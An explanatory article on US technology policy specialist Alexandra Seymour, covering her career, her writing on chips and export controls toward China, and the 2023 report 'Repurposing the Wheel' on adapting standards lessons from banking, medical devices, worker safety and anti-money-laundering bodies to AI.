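# Alexandra Seymour on AI standards and US technology strategy

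## Seymour's career and her views on technology competition with China

Alexandra Seymour is an American technology policy specialist who has worked on artificial intelligence, semiconductors and cybersecurity for a Washington think tank, committees in both houses of Congress and the White House. She and three co-authors wrote "Repurposing the Wheel" (November 2023), a report on lessons for AI from standards in older industries. She later held government posts that involved AI standards. Her writing on these standards is part of a wider argument about how the United States should compete with China.

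### Career

Seymour has a degree in politics from Washington and Lee University. She worked at the Pentagon during Donald Trump's first term. There she wrote speeches for the deputy secretary of defense and advised a more junior official on organised crime and on cutting off funding for threats to the United States, according to CNAS's staff profile *Alexandra Seymour*. She also worked in the communications office of the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy and defence staff. She then joined CalypsoAI, a startup that tests and secures AI systems, first as chief of staff and later as public policy manager.

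By August 2022 she was at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a non-partisan think tank on defence and foreign policy. Most of her signed work dates from the following year. *Alexandra Seymour in the News*, a page from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, where she was also a visiting fellow, lists articles and press comments from October 2022 to June 2023 on Chinese drones, face recognition, commercial spyware, smartphone privacy and chips. The last item is an article on hiring and credentials. She worked as a generalist, and much of this output consists of a sentence or two quoted in a reporter's story.

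After CNAS, Seymour worked in Congress, where she handled AI, quantum technology and the CHIPS and Science Act (the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories and research) for the Senate Commerce Committee and was staff director of the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee. She also co-founded an association for congressional staff who work on AI. Her published biographies give no dates for these posts. She then joined the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, where she became principal deputy assistant national cyber director for policy. INSA's *Alexandra Seymour*, a profile from a professional association for the intelligence and national security field, describes her as the principal staff member responsible for forming and carrying out national cybersecurity policy.

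In that post she spoke for the administration, so her statements are weaker evidence of her own opinions than the articles she signed earlier. At a conference on 19 February 2026, according to CyberScoop's *ONCD official says Trump administration aims to bolster AI use for defense* (2026), she said that the government would promote American cybersecurity standards for AI and establish best practices for deploying it securely. The government wanted companies and agencies to adopt AI tools for defence quickly, without giving attackers more ways in. On plans to train cyber workers, she said that the White House "does not want to reinvent the wheel", a phrase close to the title of her 2023 report.

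Her other theme that month was deterrence. Defense One's *Cyber responses will be ‘linked to adversary actions,’ involve industry* (2026) reports her saying that foreign attacks on American networks would carry consequences, and that Washington would coordinate its responses with companies and smaller governments. The administration released the national cyber strategy meant to set out this policy in early March. At seven pages, the strategy could do little more than set a direction. Defense One's *Trump's new cyber strategy calls for tougher responses to threats* (2026) noted that it was notably shorter than its predecessors from the Biden and first Trump administrations.

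Seymour did not stay long to carry it out. In May 2026, Nextgov/FCW's *Top White House cyber policy official to soon depart* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people, that she would leave within about a week. In the article, a policy executive for community banks praised her for making sure industry's views reached national cyber policy. The article also reported growing doubts in industry and government about whether the office's leadership could keep up with AI models capable of dangerous hacking. The administration had just shelved an executive order on AI and cybersecurity after companies worried about overregulation, but it issued one on 2 June. The Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order* (2026) discusses that order.

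Seymour is now senior director of government affairs at Playground Global, a venture capital firm that invests in early-stage hardware and science companies, and a nonresident senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. At Playground, according to the Hudson Institute's *Alexandra Seymour*, she helps the firm's companies navigate policy, win funding without giving up shares, and shape their position towards regulators. This work gives her a professional interest in AI rules and chip subsidies, which is relevant to anything she writes about them from now on.

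### Standards and the bodies that work on them

A standard is an agreed rule, guideline or set of characteristics for a product or process, meant for repeated use. For example, standards fix the dimensions of shipping containers and can guide how a hospital sterilises instruments. Many standards are voluntary, and companies adopt them because their customers or insurers expect it. A standard becomes mandatory when a law or a regulator requires it, and legislators often write existing voluntary standards into law. Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection, auditing or certification that shows whether a product or organisation meets a standard. Accreditation bodies check the certifiers themselves, so that certificates from different laboratories mean the same thing.

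In the United States, much of this work goes through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes measurement methods and voluntary frameworks and has no power to regulate. Congress directed it to write such a framework for the risks of AI. Responding to NIST's request for information, the Stanford Cyber Policy Center called the job monumental, because NIST's earlier frameworks had each dealt mainly with one kind of digital risk, such as cybersecurity, while this one would in effect have to cover digital risk in general. NIST issued the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It has since requested advice on securing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted more than 80 substantive comments on that request.

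Think tanks supply much of the advice in such consultations. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University that published "Repurposing the Wheel", contributes regularly. Its *Comment on NIST RFI Related to the Executive Order Concerning Artificial Intelligence* discusses red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and what should count as an AI error or incident. CNAS researchers, by contrast, write about standards mainly as something that countries compete over.

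### A technology strategy with Europe

That approach draws a good deal on the work of Martijn Rasser, who directed the CNAS technology programme in which Seymour worked. Rasser had argued for a national technology strategy in "The American AI Century" (2019) and "Taking the Helm" (2021), both published before Seymour worked there. Under such a strategy, a government should decide which technologies matter most to its security and prosperity, then coordinate its policies on research funding, visas for skilled workers, export controls and relations with allies, which different departments would otherwise run for their own purposes. In an article that CNAS (2022) later recirculated, Rasser and a colleague, Megan Lamberth, called for "a whole-of-government effort to safeguard American technological leadership."

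Seymour and Rasser co-wrote CNAS's *Lighting the Path*, a report published on 30 August 2022 that extends the idea across the Atlantic, with Lamberth, Carisa Nietsche, Emily Jin, Hannah Kelley and Emily Kilcrease. The report does not identify which passages Seymour wrote, so no single recommendation should be read as hers. She did not co-write everything that Rasser's programme published at the time. CNAS's *Reports* lists Rasser and three other colleagues for "Reboot", a framework for American industrial policy.

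*Lighting the Path* claims that autocracies are building their own technological order, with surveillance at home and control of supply chains abroad, and that the United States and Europe will lose ground to them unless they act together. It says the allies must first manage their disputes, above all over data and privacy, where Europe has laws and the United States has a patchwork. To that end, it recommends that Congress pass a national privacy law. The allies can then promote their own technology through joint research and attention to talent, and protect it by aligning their export controls and their screening of foreign investment. The paper also calls for talks on controlling outbound investment.

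The report's advice on AI is mostly about standards. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, then still a draft, would be legally binding on companies, while the US framework from NIST, also in preparation, would be voluntary. The report recommends that the EU and the US make the underlying standards compatible. This is sensible and practical, because a company could then test its system once and use the results in both markets, even though only the EU's rules would be binding. Otherwise it would have to pay for testing twice, and a small firm may give up one of the markets. The report also proposes joint regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

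For standard-setting in general, the authors wanted governments to give companies incentives to take part, train more people for it, and take contests for the leadership of standards bodies seriously. They also asked each side to appoint a standards coordinator. Their reasoning was probably that companies and technical experts do much of the drafting in committee, so a country whose experts don't take part has little say in the resulting standards.

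A reader might agree with all this and still reasonably wonder what to do first.

The summary alone lists 44 recommendations without ranking them or estimating their costs, and some are in tension with each other. For example, they include both a new multilateral system of export controls and small, improvised coalitions to control the most critical technologies. Both may be needed, but a government with limited diplomatic time has to choose. There is also some evidence that the advice on standards was not followed. Nearly four years later, the German Marshall Fund (2026) was still urging the United States, Europe and Japan to move beyond ad hoc coordination, engage companies more effectively and invest in a new generation of standards experts.

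### Protecting chip design

*Lighting the Path* included semiconductors among its seven fields and warned the allies against a subsidies race. Four months later, Seymour made a related argument under her own name in *Semi-protecting semiconductors poses a risk to national security*, an op-ed published by The Hill on 4 January 2023. It responds to the $1.7 trillion spending bill that Congress had passed in December. The bill funded incentives for chip factories and tightened supply chain protections against major Chinese chip companies.

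Seymour approved of the general direction. She argued that specialised supply chains are cheap until a trading relationship turns into dependence, and gave the example of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which she said makes about half of the world's semiconductors. (That figure is closer to TSMC's share of contract manufacturing, where one company makes chips that others have designed, than to its share of all chips.) In May 2023 she told Kagubare (2023), in *Rising Tensions Over Taiwan Prompts US to Take Proactive Approach in Cyberspace*, that a new cyber defence bill was probably in part a response to fears of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

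But Seymour did not want the United States to copy the whole chip supply chain at home. Japan and the European Union were also investing, and each ally could build on what it already did well. The United States was strong in design, with 49 percent of the world market by her figure. Design determines where a chip can be used and how efficient it will be, and it requires more research than any other stage. A government that funds new factories but neglects design may therefore lose its lead in design while it is still building up manufacturing. In a bill of more than 4,100 pages, she found little on design beyond reports and strategies, and few references to intellectual property or research security, which is the protection of research from theft and misuse.

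In the op-ed, Seymour also traces the gap to the 1970s, when American chip companies defeated a proposal to extend copyright to chips because they wanted to keep taking apart and studying each other's products. She argued that loose protection, which suited an industry of domestic rivals, serves that industry badly when a foreign state is also copying.

Seymour's history stops before 1984, when Congress passed the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act, which gave chip layouts their own ten-year protection but still allowed reverse engineering. The CHIPS and Science Act, passed only five months before she wrote, also included research security rules. Designs were therefore protected even though one spending bill did not address the issue, and her claim that entrepreneurs have little incentive to innovate without such protection did not apply to the United States. Her case would have been stronger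 had she shown where existing laws fail, for instance in enforcement against thieves abroad.

Her main point still holds. Factory subsidies do not by themselves stop the theft of designs, and money spent duplicating what an ally makes well cannot be spent on anything else. CNAS was still working on the same problem in May 2025, when the question had become how to restrict chip imports. CNAS (2025) advised the government to align any trade protection for semiconductors with its AI strategy and to invest in understanding the supply chain better. Seymour had treated reports on tracing chips as insubstantial compared with protecting designs. Her former colleagues gave such information more weight, arguing that a government without a clear picture of the supply chain is likely to make imprecise policy.

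### The warning about lower-end chips

Subsidies and intellectual property law protect domestic technology, while export controls are meant to keep technology from a rival. Export controls began as limits on goods with a clear military purpose, as CNAS's *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023) explains, and the United States has used them more as civilian technologies have gained military uses. In October 2022, it restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

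Six months later, Athey (2023) asked whether this would work in *Old tactics could slow China's advances in technology race*, a National Journal article. Seymour replied that the controls targeted high-end chips to slow China's progress in AI and quantum computing, but that China might learn to reach its goals with lower-end chips. She did not predict when this might happen or how well it would work. She also thought the United States still led in research quality, as measured by citations, regardless of how much research China produced.

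Whether she was right depends on what "lower-end" means. The term could cover legacy chips, the older and larger kind found in cars and household appliances, where China had room to expand. The Federation of American Scientists' *Using Targeted Industrial Policy to Address National Security Implications of Chinese Chips* describes heavy Chinese subsidies for legacy chips, which it defines as those made with processes of 28 nanometres or larger, and says that American sanctions had done nothing to undermine their production. This evidence is about manufacturing and does not show that anyone can train a leading AI model on such chips. Making them in large numbers can leave other countries dependent on China for them, which is a real but separate concern.

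The warning looks much more accurate if it is read more loosely, as referring to chips somewhat worse than the best. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a language model that rivalled leading American models of the time, and reported training it on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Nvidia had made the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips to stay within the 2022 limits. DeepSeek's engineers compensated by writing software that kept the chips calculating while data was in transit, which is close to what Seymour had described. V3 also made Athey's article out of date in its judgement that China had been unable to match the American surge in generative AI.

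DeepSeek's case can also support the argument for export controls. The H800 was a powerful chip that a badly drawn limit left legal to sell to China until Washington banned its sale there in October 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. A policy can slow a rival down even if the rival still produces something good. Judging whether the controls slowed DeepSeek would require knowing what it could have built with all the chips it wanted, and nobody knows that. The episode has no bearing on quantum computing, the subject that prompted Seymour's remark.

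## Lessons from banks, software and medical devices for judging AI risk

In her articles on chips, Seymour asked what the United States should withhold from a rival. Her main work on AI was more domestic and dealt with how to tell whether an AI system is safe enough to use, and what rules should follow. In *Repurposing the Wheel*, Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues (2023) looked for answers in five fields with a longer history of standards: banking, worker safety, cybersecurity, green building and medical devices.

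### How the report came about

Seymour's three co-authors, Mina Narayanan, Heather Frase and Karson Elmgren, all worked on assessing AI systems at CSET. CSET and CNAS jointly ran a working group that met five times between July and October 2022. Its members came from universities, companies, nonprofits and governments, and most had experience with AI. Invited speakers, including a former official of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explained how standards had developed in their fields. In the last session, the participants identified common themes. The four authors used these themes to draw up six takeaways and 11 recommendations, most of them for US government agencies.

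Expert discussion of a few cases is a good way to learn how regulation fails, because people who have spent years inside a regulatory system know its weaknesses. Several of the report's best points come from this kind of knowledge. But the method can't show how common a problem is, or whether a rule that works for pacemakers would work for chatbots. The organisers chose fields where standards had already taken hold, so the group had less chance to learn from failed attempts. Some claims also rest on a single speaker's remark.

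Seymour finished her part in May 2023. On 30 October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which contained more than 100 provisions on the safe development and use of AI. The report came out the following month, and several of its recommendations are tied to the order. One concerns guidance that the order had just commissioned, so the final wording of that recommendation must date from after Seymour's involvement. The authors note, though, that they had completed many of the recommendations before the order.

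They give two reasons why AI standards were slow to emerge. People disagree on how to define AI, which makes it hard to agree on how to measure it. AI also changes quickly and varies with its use, so a standard for one type of system may soon be obsolete or may not fit another. AI in a weapon, for example, needs very different scrutiny from AI in an online shop.

The lack of a definition is probably the smaller problem. US law counts both tongue depressors and pacemakers as medical devices, and the FDA handles this range by sorting devices by the harm they could do.

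### Failures that spread

The report's first takeaway is that an assessment of an AI system should also cover whatever depends on that system. Bank regulators already work this way. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international committee that sets standards for supervising banks, uses five indicators to decide which banks are critical to the financial system:

- size
- cross-jurisdictional activity, meaning business in other countries
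- interconnectedness, or how much the bank owes other financial institutions and they owe it
- substitutability, or how easily other banks could take over its services
- complexity, which makes a failed bank harder to wind up

A bank that scores high on these measures must hold more capital, so that it can absorb larger losses before becoming insolvent. The score reflects how much damage the bank's failure would do to everyone else, not how likely the bank is to fail. Separating the two is useful for AI because it is often easier to count what relies on a model than to estimate the chance that the model will go wrong.

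A related rule comes from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. It requires the most important banks to keep enough loss-absorbing funds and debt that they can fail without bringing down others. Narayanan and colleagues describe the rule as a range within which each bank may choose. One speaker told the group that banks typically choose the highest ratio of debt to assets allowed because it is the most profitable, despite the greater risk. The authors conclude that when one end of a standard's range is the most profitable, its drafters should expect most firms to choose it.

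One speaker's comment is weak evidence, and "range" loosely describes a rule that mainly sets minimums. Still, the logic is sound and applies to AI. If a standard accepts error rates between 1 and 5 percent, and lower rates cost more to achieve, its drafters should ask whether they would accept a 5 percent error rate in every system.

Failures can also spread through software, because developers build programs from components other people wrote, and a flaw in one component passes to everything built on it. A 2021 executive order directed NIST and the Commerce Department to issue guidance on securing this supply chain. The report lists several obstacles, including the variety of suppliers and the lack of criteria for trustworthy software. Open-source AI models have the same weakness. An attacker can slip a malicious update into software a model depends on, and local copies of a model can pull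 in updates from the original, so a flaw can spread quickly.

Closed models can pass on flaws too. The report's example is OpenAI's GPT-4, which at the time supported Instacart's shopping assistant, a business product called EinsteinGPT and Snapchat's My AI chatbot. A flaw in GPT-4 would probably have reached all three products and a very large number of people. However, companies add their own instructions and filters to a model, which can block some of its flaws and introduce new ones.

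The comparison with banks fails in one respect. Banks can bring each other down because they owe each other money, whereas applications built on the same model fail together because they share a defect. Extra capital helps a bank through a crisis, but AI has no obvious equivalent. The authors seem right to borrow the regulators' way of measuring dependence but not their capital rules.

Under Recommendation 1, owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, would track the interdependencies of their AI systems. They would develop measurable indicators, such as how many jurisdictions use a system and whether substitutes exist, and publish them in "profiles", which are versions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework adapted to a particular use. Other organisations could then save money by reusing the indicators, and NIST or another agency could later turn them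 into standard metrics. The authors could have weighed the risk that publishing these interdependencies would also help attackers.

Under Recommendation 2, the White House's science office and its Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending and management, would require agencies to look for risks from the links between their own AI systems and other entities. Each agency would work through scenarios in which a supplier or a downstream application causes a problem or is harmed by one. It would also plan its response in advance, including when to trigger a fail-safe and when to shut the system down.

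### Devices that change after testing

The second takeaway is that testing should match the risk and continue as a system changes. The model for this is the FDA, which sorts medical devices into three classes, with Class I the lowest risk and Class II moderate. Class III includes pacemakers and other devices that support life or are implanted in the body, and whose failure could cause serious injury. These devices must always go through testing, even if they are similar to existing ones.

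The FDA offers quicker routes for less risky devices. A new kind of device normally faces a demanding review because it has no safety record. Under the De Novo pathway, the FDA can place such a device in Class I or II if the agency has reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective.

A device that resembles an earlier one can instead rely on "substantial equivalence". The maker names an existing device, called the predicate, and shows that the new one has the same intended use. The new device must also have the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source, or different ones that raise no new concerns about safety or effectiveness. This works because engineers can usually trace a device's dangers to known features. For example, electric current above a certain level can electrocute someone, so a new device that stays below that level doesn't raise that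 concern again.

The weakness of this system is predicate creep. Each small change looks harmless beside the previous version, but the changes accumulate and interact until the device differs greatly from the one originally tested. Some predicates never went through the current approval process because they predate it. Speakers at the workshop mentioned a proposal to bar predicates more than ten years old. The authors are wary of it because the old devices tend to be simpler and better understood, and manufacturers recall them less often.

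A hypothetical example shows how creep could work in AI. Suppose a model that reads medical scans misses 4 percent of tumours when a regulator tests it. The developer may release an update without a new review if it raises the miss rate by no more than half a percentage point over the previous version. If the developer releases ten updates that each add 0.4 points, none of them needs a review, but the model ends up missing 8 percent of tumours, twice the rate the regulator found.

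If the rule had compared each update with the tested version, the second update would have failed, at 4.8 percent. Each step is also hard to detect, because in a test on 1,000 tumours, 0.4 points amounts to four extra misses, which chance could easily produce. Comparing every update with the same fixed version therefore helps a great deal, but only with dangers that the test measures.

Narayanan and colleagues give three reasons why substantial equivalence fits AI badly:

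- Developers adjust models gradually, during development and after release, so a model may drift until its predicate is a poor comparison.
- Researchers have a limited theoretical understanding of AI. They often can't say in advance what a change in training data or model size will do, so they can't easily say whether it raises a new safety concern.
- A system's behaviour can change even if nobody alters its design. Two systems that look equivalent in the laboratory may respond differently to the places where people use them.

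They conclude that equivalence may hold only roughly, and only for AI systems that have not yet been deployed. The lack of theory is the most damaging of the three reasons. A regulator can handle drift by retesting, and different settings by testing in each. But a predicate is meant to avoid a test by reasoning from known features to known risks, and for AI that reasoning is mostly unavailable.

### Deciding when to test again

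Recommendation 3 applies this lesson to the Pentagon, where the rigour of testing typically depends on how the military acquires a system, what it costs, or both. According to the report, a system that costs at least $3.065 billion to procure, in 2020 dollars, counts as a major programme and gets more test planning, resources and oversight. Cost was a fairly good sign of a system's importance when the expensive items were ships and aircraft.

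A threshold based on cost works badly for AI. Cheap software that misclassifies objects or gives a commander faulty advice can do great harm while costing billions of dollars less than the threshold. The authors therefore want separate thresholds for AI that would trigger different levels of testing. They don't say what the thresholds should be, which leaves the hardest part to the Pentagon. The thresholds could follow the model of the FDA's classes, which depend on what happens when a device fails.

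Under Recommendation 4, agencies should set up processes for retesting AI systems over time. People should review a system that affects safety or rights at least once a year and after any significant change. Agencies should introduce new features gradually, since larger models sometimes show abilities that nobody predicted. They should also write down which changes require a new test and share those rules with one another. NIST and others should study how small changes affect safety, so that agencies can eventually set thresholds for re-approval.

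### What happened to the recommendations

At first, federal policy moved closer to the report's position. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required a human review at least once a year and after significant modifications, with renewed testing in real-world conditions. It also directed agencies to expand new features incrementally where possible.

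The report deserves little of the credit for this. OMB had released a draft before the report appeared, and the authors noted that annual reviews might become mandatory. They also quoted the draft's sentence on assessing how an AI system might fail because of variables outside it, and asked OMB to spell out interdependencies. OMB kept that sentence word for word in the final memo. The memo did tell agencies to test components that rely on the AI, which covers part of what Recommendation 2 sought.

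President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The revocation removed the instruction on critical infrastructure that Recommendation 1 had built on. In April, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) replaced the earlier memo.

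Federal AI policy changed less under the new president than might be expected. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the new memo merged "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one "high-impact" category and kept testing, impact assessments and monitoring for it. Agencies must still reassess a system after a significant modification and must watch for changes after deployment. But reviews now need only be "periodic" rather than at least annual, and the required practices don't include a check for interdependencies.

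The new memo also defines a significant modification, which the report did not. It is an update, or a change in how people use the system, that "meaningfully alters" the AI's impact and makes earlier evaluations misleading. The definition is sensible, but it can miss the combined effect of small updates. None of the ten updates in the tumour example would clearly meet it, although together they doubled the number of missed tumours. An agency would catch this drift only by monitoring the system and comparing the results with the original test.

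Neither memo applies to AI that is part of a national security system, so neither gave the Pentagon the thresholds that Recommendation 3 called for in weapons and other military systems.

The FDA has gone further on changing systems, with a tool that the report does not discuss. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker of an AI device describes in advance the modifications it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their effects. The agency reviews the plan together with the device. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker can then carry out the listed changes without a new submission for each. This limits creep, because the regulator sees the intended changes before the maker carries them out. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, two years before the workshop, according to Covington's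 *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

A plan can cover only the changes that a maker foresees, and generative AI makes changes harder to foresee. A device built on another company's model may change when that company updates the model. Both takeaways apply in that case, since the drift comes from a supplier. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists other parts that can change, including prompts, guardrails and the way a device retrieves information.

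In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper asking for advice on the problem. According to Covington, the agency wants to know how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, for instance through contracts or technical controls. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file information about their models, which device makers could cite with permission. The device maker would still be responsible for evaluating the finished device.

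None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is for discussion only, and MedTech Dive reported in September that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports in its article *GenAI* that the paper has drawn more than 500 comments with widely differing advice.

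### The missing measures of harm

A sceptic could object that the comparison assumes a measure of harm that AI lacks. Bank regulators can count debts and losses in dollars, and a device regulator can look up how much current stops a heart, but nobody has a comparable unit for the harm an AI system might do across all its uses. Without one, officials can't follow the otherwise good advice to "calibrate testing to risk". The authors partly concede this when they blame slow progress on the lack of accepted metrics.

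Narayanan and colleagues suggest starting with crude measures and improving them. Infrastructure operators would devise their own indicators of interdependence before NIST standardised any. Researchers would study small changes before regulators set thresholds for re-approval, and those thresholds could be qualitative. To judge whether a standard works, they suggest starting with a simple measure, such as comparing how often different organisations suffer cybersecurity incidents, and refining it as information comes in.

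This answer works well for interdependence, because an operator can count the systems that rely on one model without any theory of harm. The Basel indicators came only after the 2008 financial crisis had shown regulators what to count. The answer is much weaker for re-approval, where someone has to decide how much worsening is acceptable. Incident counts can also mislead, because an organisation that looks harder for failures will find more.

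The FDA's experience suggests that the problem remains even where regulators have decades of practice. In a 2026 paper, the agency proposed rating generative AI devices on two scales: how far the software directs or takes action, and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Covington found it unclear how these ratings would relate to the three existing device classes. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales in principle but complains that manufacturers and reviewers lack a consistent basis for placing a device on them.

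The Chamber's complaint is fair, even though the Chamber is a business lobby and also does not want the ratings to determine which approval route a device must take. It adds that if a small difference in rating brings a large difference in regulatory burden, manufacturers may design their products around the boundary rather than the actual risk. According to the workshop speaker, banks had responded to their own rules in much the same way.

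## Lessons on compliance help, certification and public pressure

The remaining four takeaways of "Repurposing the Wheel" are about getting companies to use standards and finding out whether the standards do any good. A rule about retesting, for example, achieves little if small companies can't afford to follow it and nobody notices when large ones ignore it.

### Advice kept apart from inspection

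Complying with a standard can be expensive. Narayanan and colleagues report that BSI Group, the UK's national standards body, charged about $280 an hour to audit quality management for medical devices and about $480 an hour to review technical documents. For AI, they cite an EU study that estimated compliance would cost a small business a couple of hundred thousand euros for one high-risk product if the business didn't already have a quality management system. A large company can spread that cost over many products, but a small one may decide not to launch.

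The third takeaway is that governments should help such firms comply, and the model is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US worker safety agency. OSHA's inspectors, who usually arrive without notice, issue citations and fines, while a separate staff of advisers runs seminars and explains the rules. In fiscal year 2022 the advisers reached 2.7 million people through more than 6,200 outreach activities. State governments also offer smaller firms a free consultation at the workplace. The consultant doesn't report violations to the inspectors. The firm must correct the problems before the case closes, and OSHA suspends enforcement inspections until then.

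The separation matters because a firm that suspects its machinery is dangerous won't ask for help if asking brings a fine. The authors leave out the protection's limits. OSHA can still inspect after a death or a worker's complaint, and a consultant must refer a firm for enforcement if it refuses to fix a serious hazard. Any version for AI would need similar exceptions, or a company could use a consultation to keep inspectors away from a system that is already hurting people.

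Under Recommendation 5, Congress would create a pilot AI Compliance Assistance Office in the Commerce Department. It would hire technical experts and build relationships with companies before any regulation was in place, and other agencies could copy it later. The authors suggest housing it in the US Commercial Service, which helps American businesses export.

The difficulty is that employers take advice from OSHA's advisers partly because its inspectors may fine them. The authors proposed advisers for AI expecting that rules would follow. It is unclear whether Congress took up the idea, but federal policy has since moved away from such rules. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) describes a shift in the United States, the European Union, Britain and Australia from preventing harm towards promoting productivity. The Australian government dropped its plan for mandatory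 guardrails on high-risk AI.

A small office could still be useful if it instead explained state and foreign AI laws to companies. Colorado and Utah have passed AI laws, and the EU's AI Act applies to American companies that sell there. The Commercial Service already advises exporters, so it would be well suited to explaining the foreign rules.

### Paywalls, anonymous reports and lenient certifiers

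Federal regulations often refer to private standards, which saves the government from writing its own. But the standards remain under copyright, so a company may have to pay hundreds of dollars to read part of the law it must follow, or travel to Washington to see a paper copy. AI standards have the same problem. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) gives the price of ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard on how organisations manage AI, as 199 Swiss francs, or about $250.

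The fourth takeaway is that third parties can remove such barriers. The American Society of Safety Professionals, for example, includes access to industry standards in its $180 annual membership. Under Recommendation 7, professional organisations would set up funds to buy AI standards for smaller businesses. These funds would help with the lesser cost, since the price of a $250 document is trivial beside a compliance bill of a couple of hundred thousand euros. A better argument against paywalls is that they make it hard for academics, journalists and charities to criticise standards.

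Under Recommendation 7, professional organisations would also protect whistleblowers and collect reports of AI risks that nobody can trace to a particular company. The existing AI Incident Database draws on media reports, so it misses failures that stay inside a company. OSHA's rulemaking is a partial precedent. Industry associations can submit anonymous consensus opinions on its proposed rules, which eases their members' worries about liability. But untraceable reports are hard to check, and a reader may not be able to tell whether several of them describe the same failure.

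Companies generally choose their own certifiers, so a strict certifier can lose customers to a lenient one, which makes certificates less meaningful. In green building, national bodies address this by accrediting the certifiers. Recommendation 6 is for the White House budget office, OMB, to commission an independent study of how accreditation should work for AI. Existing accreditors would do the job by default, with engineering and computing associations as an alternative. That alternative needs care because the engineers' association IEEE already offers an AI ethics certification, so as an accreditor it would be judging its competitors.

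The reasoning about lenient certifiers is convincing, but accreditation only makes certifiers consistent. If the test measures little, they will all apply the same poor test. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a presentation from March 2026, lists conformity assessment among the topics that need more scientific work before standardisation. A study of accreditation would have been cheap and sensible in 2023, but accrediting certifiers for general-purpose AI may still be premature.

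### Standards without legal force

The fifth takeaway is that governance doesn't always need regulation. One example is Leadership in Energy and Environmental Design (LEED), a green building standard with criteria ranging from water use to bicycle parking. The U.S. Green Building Council, a private non-profit, writes it and can update it quickly because no regulator has to approve the changes. Developers adopted LEED voluntarily to show their buildings were sustainable and to save money over time through efficiency. The federal government later made it a baseline for its own buildings.

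AI companies have weaker reasons to do the same. An efficient building recovers some of its cost through lower bills, but testing a hiring system for discrimination may bring its developer no visible return. Mueller and Yoo, who favour voluntary standards, concede this.

The other example is the Cybersecurity Framework, which NIST issued in February 2014 for critical infrastructure and revised in April 2018 to suit organisations of all kinds. Narayanan and colleagues show that it influenced later standards and training requirements, but they give no evidence that organisations using it had fewer breaches. They also consider four years between versions too slow for AI.

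To address the delay, Recommendation 9 proposes that NIST run an online portal as an unofficial addendum to its AI Risk Management Framework. Companies could use it to report advances, such as a jump in capabilities or a fall in the resources needed to reach them. NIST staff would check submissions for quality and use them when revising the framework. Companies have an interest in making their own products look good, so the portal's value would depend almost entirely on that check.

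### A Financial Action Task Force for AI

The report's most ambitious proposal borrows from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Three times a year, the FATF publishes two lists of countries with weak enforcement. It monitors countries on the grey list more closely while they fix their deficiencies. It calls on its members to apply extra checks, and sometimes countermeasures, to countries on the black list. According to Narayanan and colleagues, 72 of 98 listed countries had reformed and come off the lists.

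Recommendation 8 is for the United States to start discussions in the G7 about an equivalent for AI. The grey list would name companies and countries that had engaged in "questionable conduct around AI". The black list would name those with a documented history of unsafe behaviour and a resistance to change, including any that routinely released harmful products.

This goes well beyond the FATF precedent. The FATF lists countries, not individual banks, and judges them against detailed standards it wrote beforehand. "Questionable conduct" is so vague that two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether a company was guilty of it. Judging countries would also be awkward, since the United States would be an early candidate for the grey list if the test were whether a country had binding AI rules. A G7 list that named mainly Chinese companies would look like part of the technology contest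 that Seymour wrote about elsewhere, and China would probably ignore it.

It is also doubtful that shame makes the FATF's lists work. The paper describes them as "naming and shaming" and calls them non-regulatory. But extra checks make it slower and more expensive for banks to deal with a listed country, and a finance minister would want to end that even without any embarrassment. The figure of 72 removals doesn't show how much shame and expense each contributed, or how many countries would have reformed anyway.

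AI has no equivalent of the banking network through which a listing could take effect. Governments could create one by refusing to buy from blacklisted companies, but that would make the list a form of regulation, and companies would reasonably demand evidence and a right of appeal. The anonymous reports in Recommendation 7 couldn't serve as that evidence, because nobody could trace them to a company.

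The G7 has taken a gentler approach. Its leaders published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, on the day President Biden signed his AI order. Companies can now publish reports on how they follow the code, which gives participants good publicity without naming offenders. It is unclear whether G7 governments have discussed listing them.

### Slow standards and uncertain results

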